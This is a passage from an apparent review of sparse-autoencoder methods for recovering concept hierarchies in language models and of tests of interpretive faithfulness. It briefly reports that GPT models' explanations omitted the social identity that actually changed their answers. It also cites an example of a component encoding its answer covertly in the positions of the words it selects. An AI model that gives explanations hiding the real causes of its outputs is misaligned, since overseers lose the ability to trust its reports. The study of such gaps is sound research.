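Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have features in nested groups, each containing all the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues adapted them to language models in 2025. Each group has to reconstruct the model's activations using only its own features, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups.

In the dog example, suppose the small group contains only "animal" and the larger one contains both "animal" and "dog". If "animal" is inactive on dogs, the small group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If "animal" is active at 1, only the "dog" part is missing and the error is 1. The larger group can reconstruct the dog perfectly in both cases. Keeping "animal" inactive therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error, which outweighs the 0.59 it saves in activity unless λ is large.

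Matryoshka SAEs considerably reduce absorption. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured absorption scores on Gemma 2 2B of 51.4 for a standard SAE and 12.7 for a Matryoshka SAE, where lower is better. The Matryoshka design orders features from broad to narrow but doesn't assign children to parents, so researchers have to find any link between a particular pair of features afterwards.

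Jin and colleagues change the loss in another way, with a penalty that covers many inputs together. For each feature, it squares the activations across a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. Take a batch of three other animals and one dog:

- With separate features, "animal" has the activations 1, 1, 1 and 1, and "dog" has 0, 0, 0 and 1. The penalty is √4 + √1 = 3.
- With the merged feature, "animal" has 1, 1, 1 and 0, and "dog" has 0, 0, 0 and 1.41. The penalty is √3 + √2 = 3.15.

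Separate features now incur a smaller penalty. The full method also gives more weight to pairs with similar decoder vectors, which increases the difference. But this requires the parent to be more common than the child. If half of the animals in the batch were dogs, the two versions would incur the same penalty before the weighting. Jin and colleagues found that a related condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs of features affected by absorption. Like the Matryoshka loss, this penalty does not specify which features are parents and which are children.

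### Matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues (2025) changed how an SAE selects its features by using an older technique called matching pursuit. It picks the feature closest to the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then picks the feature closest to what is left. If this removes the broad part of an activation first, the remainder should contain the finer distinctions. According to Cao and colleagues, the method recovered a known hierarchy from artificial data, while neither standard nor Matryoshka SAEs could fully reconstruct that hierarchy.

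The results on GPT-2 small were less encouraging. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than any other design, but its features showed more splitting and absorption than a standard SAE's and were harder to interpret.

The dog example suggests a possible reason. If the SAE already has the merged vector (0.71, 0.71), that vector's dot product with a dog's activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for "animal". Matching pursuit therefore picks the merged feature first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so it never picks "animal". The method selects the largest contributions first, so it goes from broad to narrow only if the broad features contribute most.

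### Children that need an active parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds parent and child features into the SAE itself. Its design follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for *corgi* is the vector for *dog* plus a refinement. A top-level SAE learns the broad features. Each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active and keeps just one child at a time. The loss also includes the top level's reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.1, so that the broad features have to be meaningful themselves instead of only switching on their children.

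The researchers trained this hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE. One broad feature responds to words about weddings and marriage, including the Serbian *svadba* and the Hindi *shaadi*. Its child features include ones for engagement and divorce.

The SAE's design fixes the structure of this hierarchy. There are always two levels, every parent has the same number of possible children (16 or 64 in the experiments), and a child can never be active without its parent. The structure would be the same if the input were random numbers. Only the meanings of the parent and child features can provide evidence about Gemma, so it matters whether engagement and divorce belong under marriage.

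Cao and colleagues use a similar gate in their Tree SAE but allow more levels and let children change parents. They object that the usual way of finding links can pair unrelated features. In one of their SAEs, a feature for words such as *today* and *morning* seemed to have a child that responded to *Republican* and *Democrat*, because the time feature was active whenever the political one was. But it was only weakly active, and the two had no meaning in common. Features that are active on a large share of tokens cause the same problem, because nearly every other feature looks like their child. One such feature, active on 20% of the test tokens, had no recognisable meaning.

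They therefore added a condition based on the features' vectors:

score = min(t · c, t · p),

where c and p are the decoder vectors of the child and the parent, and t is the direction that a linear probe learns for the child. The score is high only if both vectors point towards the child's meaning. The time feature's vector didn't point towards the political one, so the condition rejected that link.

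Similar vectors aren't enough by themselves to identify a parent feature either. A feature for the tokens *Mon* and *Poly*, which probably picks out prefixes for numbers, matched the probe for *Monday* better than the time feature did. But it would make a poor parent because it isn't active across the range of cases a parent should cover.

During training, Tree SAE moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to parents where reconstruction needs more improvement. To test this, Cao and colleagues took 100 parents from each SAE and counted a parent-child pair as valid if both vectors were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAE had many more valid pairs than the standard, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs, even when they ignored its built-in tree and identified pairs by their activity.

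This is better evidence than the fact that children are active only with their parents, which the gate guarantees. But Cao and colleagues prove that their loss pushes pairs towards meeting this condition, so the test partly measures how well the training worked. They acknowledge that some pairs in the tree still fail the test and that the rigid structure leaves many features unused.

### Features with several parents

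A tree allows each feature only one parent, but a model may combine categories as WordNet does for *dog*, which has two parents. Shen and colleagues designed an SAE in which a feature can have no parent, one parent or several. Their method compares whole sets of possible parents. A set qualifies if

1. its members are nearly always active together when the child is active,
2. they jointly account for much of what the child contributes to the reconstruction, and
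3. the child still adds something that they don't provide.

The method then trains the SAE further so that its features fit the chosen links better, looks for links again, and repeats the cycle until little changes.

Shen and colleagues first tested the new SAE on artificial data with known links between parent and child features. They created 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Each child was active only when all its parents were. They also prepared 32 false links, such as pairs of features that were only correlated. The new SAE recovered all 24 features with the correct parents and rejected every false link. A standard SAE also recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, but it cannot represent links. Tree SAE recovered only ten features and two of the eight single-parent links.

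The standard SAE's result shows that good features and good reconstruction are not enough to establish how the features are related. The new method's perfect score is less informative about language models because the researchers built the artificial data on the method's own assumption that a child feature is active only when all its parents are.

On Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the features had neither parents nor children. Of the features with parents, 24% had more than one. One feature, for references to appellants in lawsuits, had three parents, which responded to appeal proceedings, to forms of the word *appeal*, and to the parties in a case. All three parents were active in 91% of the places where the child was, and the child was active in 99% of the places where all three parents were. Together the parents precisely describe when the child is active, but they aren't a taxonomy, because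 an appellant is a kind of party to a case and not a kind of appeal.

The number of features with parents rose from 3,125 in the first cycle to 7,091 in the last. Further training may have uncovered links that absorption had hidden, or it may have created links by adjusting the features to suit the hierarchy. Running the whole procedure on an untrained model would help distinguish these explanations. The next section covers this type of control.

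Shen and colleagues also tested how individual features affect Gemma's output. Removing their leading feature for a first letter changed the model's score for that letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for a standard SAE. This suggests that their features are more useful for controlling the model, but the test covered only individual spelling features, not the links between parent and child features.

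### Different tests, different winners

Shen and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the same layer of Gemma. They checked whether the links between parent and child features held up on new text, whether each child added something to its parents, and whether the links made sense. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the last check without being told which SAE the links came from. The table includes a design by Luo and colleagues that arranges features from several SAEs into trees.

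| Design | Absorption score (lower is better) | Single-parent links judged to make sense | All links that passed the three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, with links added afterwards | 51.4 | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka, several parents allowed | 12.7 | 30% | 25% |
| Luo and colleagues' trees | 10.2 | 57% | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23% | 19% |
| Shen and colleagues' SAE | 9.2 | 77% | 70% |

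Low absorption clearly doesn't guarantee sensible links. The standard SAE had by far the most absorption, but its links made sense more often than those of any design except Shen and colleagues' own. Tree SAE had the least absorption and the least sensible links. (Shen and colleagues say its absorption score benefited from having fewer active features.)

Tree SAE ranked first in Cao and colleagues' test of hierarchical pairs and last in this one. The two studies used different language models, but each also scored links by criteria close to those its own SAE enforces, and each ranked its own SAE first. An independent evaluation is therefore better evidence than either ranking.

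### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares existing designs, without proposing a new one or using a reference taxonomy such as WordNet. It sets out seven requirements for a good hierarchy. The table applies them to a parent feature for tennis and a child feature for tennis rackets.

| Requirement | What it means for tennis and tennis rackets |
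|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can recognise what each feature stands for. |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis". |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" resembles the other children of "tennis", such as "tennis serve". |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is active too. |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strongly active as "tennis racket". |
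| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is too. |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" tends to be more strongly active when its children are. |

Grandien and colleagues deliberately include cases in which the child is a specific aspect of the parent rather than a kind of it, such as "racket" under "tennis". A hierarchy could therefore meet all seven requirements and still disagree with WordNet's is-a links.

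Activation implication detects ordinary absorption. For a parent p and a child c, it is

implication(p, c) = Pr(p is active | c is active).

If "tennis racket" is active on 100 images and "tennis" is active on 92 of those, the score is 0.92.

Conditional correlation detects what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Write a_p(x) for the parent's activation on input x, and a_c(x) for a child's. The score is

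correlation(p) = ρ(a_p(x), max over children c of a_c(x)),

where ρ is the rank correlation across all inputs on which at least one child is active. Suppose the strongest child has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, while "tennis" has 8, 7, 6 and 5. The parent is always active and always stronger than the child, so it meets the implication and dominance requirements perfectly. But its conditional correlation is −1, the worst possible score.

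The remaining scores don't need human labels either. For example, Grandien and colleagues measure how specific a feature is by how similar the inputs that activate it are to one another. They tested this measure on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a known hierarchy, and the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because a parent category includes its children's photographs along with others.

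### Results on images

All the tests use image data, so the results may not carry over to features for words. Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. They gave Gemma images without any text.

Only the hierarchical SAE has explicit links between features. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues linked two features when at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was active. Those hierarchies therefore have high activation implication by construction, so the designs can be compared only on the other requirements. The table gives the results for CLIP, where each SAE had about 6,100 features.

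| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K SAE | 2,120 | 80 | The groups make sense, but children are rarely active with their parents, and the strengths don't match well. |
| EWG-SAE, which penalises activity differently in separate groups | 974 | 3 | It is no better than the standard SAE and often slightly worse. |
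| Matryoshka with nested groups of features | 1,012 | 2 | It has less absorption, but its children are not clearly more specific than their parents. |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | It has the deepest hierarchy, and its parents and children are often active together. |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0 | 0 | No links met the threshold. |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Parents and children are active together by design, but the children have little clear meaning. |

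The most successful design was a Matryoshka SAE that had to reconstruct each activation from its 64 strongest features, then its 128 strongest, and so on. The version with nested groups of features, the type that reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B, did less well here. Changing the 90% threshold altered the size of the hierarchies but had little effect on how the designs compared.

The deepest hierarchy contains a good deal of repetition, though. Around 1,700 of its features had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, measured as the number of images that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. Some of these features may be duplicates rather than separate categories, and they occur mostly at the lower levels, where this design seemed to have its advantage.

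The hierarchical SAE's failure shows that a hierarchy can have the correct structure but meaningless contents. One parent feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its child features had no clear connection to either. This doesn't contradict the better results on Gemma 2 2B, because those came from text and far more training data.

Matching pursuit again reconstructed activations best, leaving 6% of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the others. But it produced no hierarchy. On Gemma 4, it produced a single parent with its children in two of three runs.

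Soft absorption affected every design. Each had an average conditional correlation above zero, but also many parent features that weakened as their children became stronger. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with more active features and a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without a consistent hierarchy.

Some of the recovered groups make sense but would not match WordNet. One parent feature for birds included angels, presumably because of their wings, and a chicken feature under it had children for roosters, hens and eggs. Another parent grouped swimming pools and fishing ponds with billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this group to CLIP's training on captions, where these things share the word *pool*. WordNet would put the two meanings in different synsets, but the group seems to be an accurate finding about CLIP, much like BERT's cluster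 of grandmothers and maids.

### Predictive and taxonomic links

Any hierarchy based on which features are active together can mix taxonomic links with predictive ones, as when it places eggs under chickens or appellants under appeals. A link is taxonomic if the child is a kind of the parent, as a dog is a kind of animal. It is predictive if one feature's activity only helps predict where the other will be active. Two features can be active in the same places because of how people write, even if neither category includes the other.

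Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tried to count the two kinds in Pythia 160M. They trained SAEs on four layers at seven points in the model's training and identified 51 features that appeared in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They linked a feature to one in a later layer if the earlier feature was active on a large enough share of the later feature's tokens, the two were active together more than twice as often as chance would predict, and the link appeared in at least 80% of repeated samples.

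The hierarchy around the 51 features had 916 such links. To classify a link between features A and B, Stecher and colleagues compared the eight tokens that activated each most strongly:

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / 8.

A link counted as taxonomic if the overlap was at least 0.5 and as predictive if it was lower. Of the 916 links, 99.6% were predictive, which leaves about four taxonomic ones. The average overlap was 0.056, or less than half a token out of eight. Elsewhere in the model, 95.2% of 3,409 links were predictive.

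The rule is too strict to support the conclusion that the hierarchy contains almost no taxonomic links. The strongest tokens for an "animal" feature might be *animal*, *creature* and *wildlife*, and those for a "dog" feature *dog*, *puppy* and *terrier*. These lists share no tokens, so the rule would classify a taxonomic link as predictive. The rule also limits how many taxonomic children a parent can have. If the children's lists have no tokens in common, a parent with eight tokens can share four of them with at most two children. A parent with ten subcategories would therefore have at least eight "predictive" links, whatever the features meant.

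Individual features give better support for the predictive interpretation, at least in one branch. The top feature in that branch responds to words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as *If* and *However*. Features beneath it respond to words between slashes, to hashtags and to the starts of paragraphs. Stecher and colleagues judged only three of the broader features beneath the top one to be real specialisations of it. They attributed the other links to how words are distributed in text.

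They also tested how much the 51 features matter to Pythia's predictions. A language model had labelled 32 of them with high or medium confidence, mostly as word endings or words that organise a text. Removing all 32 together raised Pythia's prediction error by only 0.001 nats, an increase indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, raised it by 0.91 nats, compared with a total error of about 2.9. The second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.06 to 2.55), but the features that mattered most to this model's predictions were apparently not the easiest to name.

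## Why plausibility and faithfulness are hard to separate

A hierarchy that matches WordNet looks right to most readers. The match is a good reason to think the hierarchy also describes the model correctly, but not a conclusive one, because a match can arise in several ways unrelated to how the model produces its output.

### The argument from agreement

Eight animals can be arranged in 135,135 different trees in which every branch splits in two. If a method that was given no taxonomy produces the same tree as the taxonomy, it is far more likely that the tree was already present in the model's vectors than that the method matched it by luck.

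Such a tree would also help the model predict text, because people write about animals as members of categories. A model that has seen the word *dace* only a few times can still predict *scales* and *river* if it has learned that a dace is a fish. Without categories, it would have to learn these associations separately for every rare fish. Training rewards better predictions, so it should favour a model that groups things roughly as people do.

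Agreement with human concepts isn't automatic, either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE features from the image model CLIP with concepts that people had labelled in photographs. The scores were much lower for untrained SAEs and random activations than for trained SAEs, but several common measures did not distinguish these conditions.

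### Human categories inside the method

The argument requires a method that uses no information from the taxonomy, and few methods fully meet that condition. Park and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues supplied the categories themselves. Fedzechkina and colleagues used sentences from a model that had been exposed to WordNet's definitions. Clustering comes closer to meeting the condition, but Dalvi and colleagues' annotators named the clusters after seeing them, and Shani and colleagues gave their algorithm the correct number of groups.

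Human categories can also influence the result through the choice of analysis. A researcher who compares a hierarchy with WordNet has to pick a layer, a distance measure, a number of clusters and a rule for trimming the taxonomy. Suppose a model has 30 layers and none contains a hierarchy. If the layers were independent, at least one would still pass a 5% significance test about 79% of the time. A researcher who reported only the best layer would then be presenting a chance match as a finding.

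*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 case of this error, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper repeats the experiment on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes such errors. The harder cases, according to the paper, are results that are clearly better than chance but no better than those from a randomised network.

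### Human text as a common cause

Even when a method has none of these faults, a match between the taxonomy and the model's vectors may be weak evidence that the model uses the taxonomy, because, according to Nava and Wyart, the way people write shapes both.

Some invented probabilities show how much this weakens the argument.

| Account of the vectors | Probability of a match with the taxonomy |
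|---|---|
| They are arbitrary | 1 in 135,135 |
| Co-occurrence arranged them, and the model doesn't use the arrangement | 80% |
| Co-occurrence arranged them, and the model uses the arrangement | 90% |

A match nearly rules out arbitrary vectors, but it barely distinguishes between the other two accounts. A researcher who thought those two equally likely beforehand should now give "uses the arrangement" a probability of 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 53%, up from 50%. How unlikely the match would be by chance doesn't help to choose between them, because neither account attributes the match to chance.

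Categories are useful for predicting text, so even before anyone looks at a model's vectors, it may be reasonable to think the model uses categories. Finding that the vectors match human categories then adds little support for that view. To learn more, researchers need evidence that would be much more likely if the model used the hierarchy than if it didn't.

### Meaningful-looking features in untrained models

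The activations of a model that has learned nothing still preserve some of the structure in text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and randomised models.

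To score the features, Llama 3.1 70B first described each one from the text that activated it most. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the feature responded to those tokens. In many settings, features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

In a control, every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so *dog* had unrelated vectors in different sentences. Scores fell almost to chance, which suggests the scoring wasn't simply generous. An untrained network scrambles each word in much the same way every time, so an SAE can still pick the word out. For example, one feature from an untrained Pythia model responds to the word *trainers*, whether it means shoes or people, so the feature is easy to describe even though it involves no learned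 concept.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and this did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. A feature active only on *trainers* has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cow* has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. This difference matters more for a hierarchy than the average description score does, because a parent category such as *animal* has to cover many words. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't mean SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

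They scored single features, not the links between them. A control for Shen and colleagues' links should use two randomised versions of Gemma, one with the trained word embeddings and one without. Random layers on top of trained embeddings could preserve the similarity between *dog* and *cat*, so a hierarchy found in that version would come from the embeddings rather than the later layers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed the feature vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, SAEs with such restrictions scored almost as well for interpretability as normal ones (0.87 against 0.90). But at least one of the baselines left room for the feature vectors to learn, since each could turn up to about 37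 degrees from its random starting point.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four SAE designs each reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Narrow categories are rarer than broad ones, so an SAE with this bias could recover *animal* and miss most of the narrower categories under it.

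### What a successful edit shows

Plausibility and faithfulness can be hard to separate even in interventions, which change the model's output. Researchers usually push an activation along a direction they have named, such as "animal", and then check whether words from the same human category become more likely. If they do, this shows that the direction can affect the output, but the model may never use that direction when it processes ordinary text.

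A variation on the four-word model from the first section shows the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In this version, every activation has a third number that is always 0. The unembedding vectors also have a third number, which is 2 for *dog* and *tiger* and 0 for *sofa* and *cloud*. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the activation after "I have a" raises the combined probability of the two animals from 50% to 88%, exactly as the genuine animal direction does. Without this intervention, the activation's third number is always 0, so it never contributes to a prediction.

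Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that the problem extends beyond toy models. When they tested whether SAE features allow precise, targeted edits, SAEs with random parts scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. With 73,728 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some will lie close to a useful direction even if training barely shaped them. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a unit of the model's own computation.

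Removing a direction is a better way to test whether a model relies on it than adding it, because removal shows whether ordinary predictions get worse. But removing a direction that the model normally uses may change nothing if the network contains other pathways that are each sufficient for the same output, such as spare copies of a parent category. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination.

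Swapping activations between real inputs avoids directions the model never uses, because it inserts only activations the model itself produces in ordinary processing. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a scrambled order of the weekdays and asked which day comes after a given one. When they replaced one day's activation with another's, the larger models answered with the day that followed the second one in the scrambled order. The same method could test categories, by replacing the activation for *trout* with the one for *robin* and checking whether the answers about gills and feathers change together.

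### No record of the model's reasoning

Nobody can look up how a model reached an answer, so every test of faithfulness relies on some substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as a substitute because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. By the same reasoning, a panel of biologists could judge whether a hierarchy is good biology, but not whether Gemma uses it.

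They also reject a subtler test, which measures whether explanations help people work with a model. In their invented example, a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although none of the highlights show why the model made its decision. Similarly, a hierarchy could help people guess a model's answers simply because the hierarchy and the model are both usually correct about animals.

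A third warning applies to SAEs with built-in parent and child features. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. These SAEs need that testing because the gate that ties a child feature to its parent is part of the SAE, not the language model.

For hierarchies, the advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree could mean reporting that a method is reliable for places in Llama 3.1 8B and unreliable for research topics, instead of giving one answer on whether language models have hierarchies.

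They find that many existing tests assume two models reason alike if and only if their predictions match. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Reading a hierarchy from unwhitened angles fails this test, because those angles can differ between such models. But the assumption is doubtful. A model that stored every fact about every animal separately could give the same answers as one that reasoned from categories, and only the second would have a hierarchy worth describing.

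Later that year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that faithfulness isn't enough either. People who read an explanation take in a chain of causes and also attribute intentions or habits of thought to the model. An explanation that describes the causes correctly can still lead them to attribute the wrong intentions or habits. Jacovi and Goldberg call getting both right "aligned faithfulness".

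Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a system in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a decision from those words alone. The selection is faithful by the usual standard, because the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could compute the answer itself and encode it in the pattern of selected words, for instance by choosing words near the start for one answer and near the end for the other. When Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the answers from only the positions of the selected words, they did better than chance. On a set of news articles with four topics, accuracy reached 42%, compared with 25% for guessing.

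People can misread a hierarchy in the same way when they take a predictive link, such as the one from *chicken* to *egg*, for a taxonomic one. The tree may then describe the features accurately but still give readers a false belief about the model. Labels add to the risk because a feature named "animal" makes readers think of what they know about animals, even if the feature responds only to words that follow *wild* or *stuffed*.

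Tests of faithfulness have advanced since 2020, but they still rely on indirect measures. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews tests for explanations written in words. Some change a model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others make the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of that reasoning. Sun trained models to do better on one of these tests and then tested them on the rest. Gains on one test did not consistently lead to gains on the others, which suggests that the tests measure different things even though all are called tests of faithfulness.

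Sun also found some tension between faithfulness and human agreement in a comparison of ways to highlight important parts of a text. Highlighting pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between how closely the highlights matched those people chose and how far the model's confidence fell when the highlighted text was deleted. This concerns highlights, not taxonomies, but it is direct evidence that a more human-looking explanation need not be more faithful.

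The thesis describes attempts to create a reliable standard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, designed tasks where the model's output shows which intermediate steps it must have taken. Such standards are tied to the tasks researchers built them for, as Sun notes, so a concept hierarchy would need its own.

### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, offer a measure that needs neither human approval nor access to a model's activations. They compare the parts of a question that affect a model's answer with the parts that its explanation mentions. For a question x and a concept C in it, such as a person's age, they define

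CE(x, C) = the average, over other values of C, of KL(answers after the change, answers to x),

EE(x, C) = the average, over all values of C, of Pr(the explanation presents C as a reason),

faithfulness(x) = the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x.

CE is the causal effect, and EE is the effect that the explanations imply. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

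One question given to GPT-4o describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
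| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which hardly mattered, and never their wealth, which mattered most. The plain correlation is −0.50, but Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method also uses data from the other questions.

Over 30 questions about social bias, the average score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The clearest finding is that, on the bias questions, the two GPT models' explanations consistently left out people's social identity, even where changing it altered the answer.

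Applying this method to a hierarchy would require several changes. Matton and colleagues edit the question, but replacing *dolphin* with *trout* changes far more than the parent category, so the edit would have to target the part of the activation that represents the parent. They also assume that each concept can be changed without affecting the others, which isn't true of nested categories, because anything that stops being an animal also stops being a mammal. An experiment could avoid this problem by swapping siblings, such as *fish* and *mammal*, and leaving the categories above them unchanged.

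A hierarchy doesn't cite reasons, either, so something has to replace EE. A natural choice is the change that the hierarchy predicts for each property q, such as having gills:

predicted(q) = average probability of q for members of the new parent − the same average for the old parent,

observed(q) = probability of q for the edited item − its probability before the edit.

Both lines use the model's own probabilities rather than facts from biology, so a model's errors about fish would not count against it. The score would be the correlation between predicted and observed changes across many properties. Because correlation ignores scale, it would still be 1 if every observed change were a hundredth of the predicted one. The score should therefore be reported with the ratio of observed to predicted change, which would be 0.01 in that case and 1 if the edit had its full effect.

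### Training on an altered taxonomy

Plausibility and faithfulness are easiest to separate when they require different answers, and researchers can create such cases through training. Suppose two models are trained on the same text, except that in the second model's text dolphins have gills, lay eggs and count as fish. A faithful method should put *dolphin* under *mammal* in the first model and under *fish* in the second, even though the second placement looks implausible. A method that returned the same plausible tree for both models would be reflecting human expectations.

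*Latent Taxonomies* comes close to this design. It used a word generator to invent eight names and their properties, so readers could not guess where a *bisder* belongs and the model could not have learned it from earlier text. The names formed a tree with three levels of branching, and names on the same branch shared more properties. The training text stated only which names had which properties and never described the tree. These statements made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens in 5,000 steps of further training.

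Eight names fit into a balanced tree of this kind in 315 ways, so the exact match in OLMo 2 1B is unlikely to be luck, and clustering came close in Pythia 160M as well. Human plausibility can't explain this result. The study also tested behaviour. It taught each model a new property of one name, withheld that property from the name's closest sibling, and calculated

advantage = log Pr(the sibling's property, given the target) − average log Pr(properties of more distant names, given the target),

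where the target is the name from which the property was withheld. The advantage was positive, so the models extended new properties along the branches of the tree. When the researchers left out the shared properties that defined the branches, it disappeared.

The recovered tree is therefore associated with a way of generalising, which is much better evidence than a match alone. But the same sentences produced both, so the tree may not cause the generalisation. With a fixed amount of text, larger models generalised along the tree less than smaller ones, possibly because they memorised the facts one by one. Researchers could test whether clustering recovers the tree equally well from a large model that hardly generalises along it. If it does, the tree alone cannot explain the generalisation.

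The researchers then regrouped the same names into a conflicting taxonomy and continued training. The models gradually stopped generalising along the old tree, but they learned the new one less well than fresh models did. In experiments with real animals, a model that has already read about dolphins may similarly end up between the two taxonomies, so training from the start on altered text would give a cleaner result.

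Altering real text is difficult, though. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), which deals with grammar, distinguishes corpora generated from an invented vocabulary and grammar from corpora made by rewriting natural text according to rules. Generated text greatly simplifies the learning task, while rewritten text inherits errors from the tools used to analyse it. Replacing *mammal* with *fish* in text about dolphins would be easy, but the rules would also have to change *calf*, *blowhole* and *nursing*, since any of these words could keep dolphins near whales and seals in the model's representations.

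A prompt can change a taxonomy without any training. David and Fomin told models that meaningless tokens formed a tree, and in the largest Gemma and Qwen models they tested, the activations reflected each token's depth in it. The correlation was about 0.9 for small trees and 0.73 and 0.63 for the largest ones. Even the days of the week took on this arrangement when the prompt described them as a tree. But tokens at the same depth were close together and parents were farthest from their children, so ordinary clustering would probably not recover the branches. The activation-swapping experiment described earlier tested orders, not trees.

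Smaller models often kept the usual order of the days, and the form of the instruction may matter too. *ICLR* (2025) gave models examples of a new structure instead of stating a rule. The new structure appeared in the activations, but for words such as *Monday* and *Tuesday* it could not dominate the structure learned in training. A hierarchy recovered with one prompt may therefore not be the one a model uses with another, so a fair test has to use the same kind of prompt to recover the hierarchy and to measure the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

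### When the hierarchy puts dolphins among the fish

The other approach is to look for places where an ordinary model's hierarchy differs from the human one. Suppose a method recovers a hierarchy of 1,000 animals, and 950 of them have the same parent as in WordNet. Only the other 50 can help determine whether the recovered hierarchy or WordNet describes the model better, because both make the same predictions about the 950.

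Suppose *dolphin* is one of the 50, and the recovered hierarchy puts it under *fish*. If the model treats dolphins as fish, it should make the mistakes that follow, such as saying they have gills. WordNet puts dolphins under mammals, so it predicts no such mistakes. The researchers ask the model about properties that separate fish from mammals and record the probability it gives to "yes". These figures are invented.

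| Property | Fish, average | Land mammals, average | Dolphin | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Has scales | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Lays eggs | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

A simple score expresses how far an animal has moved from the mammals towards the fish:

shift = (animal − mammals) / (fish − mammals).

For gills, the dolphin's shift is (0.72 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.74. The dolphin's average shift over the three properties is 0.65, so the model treats dolphins as about two-thirds fish.

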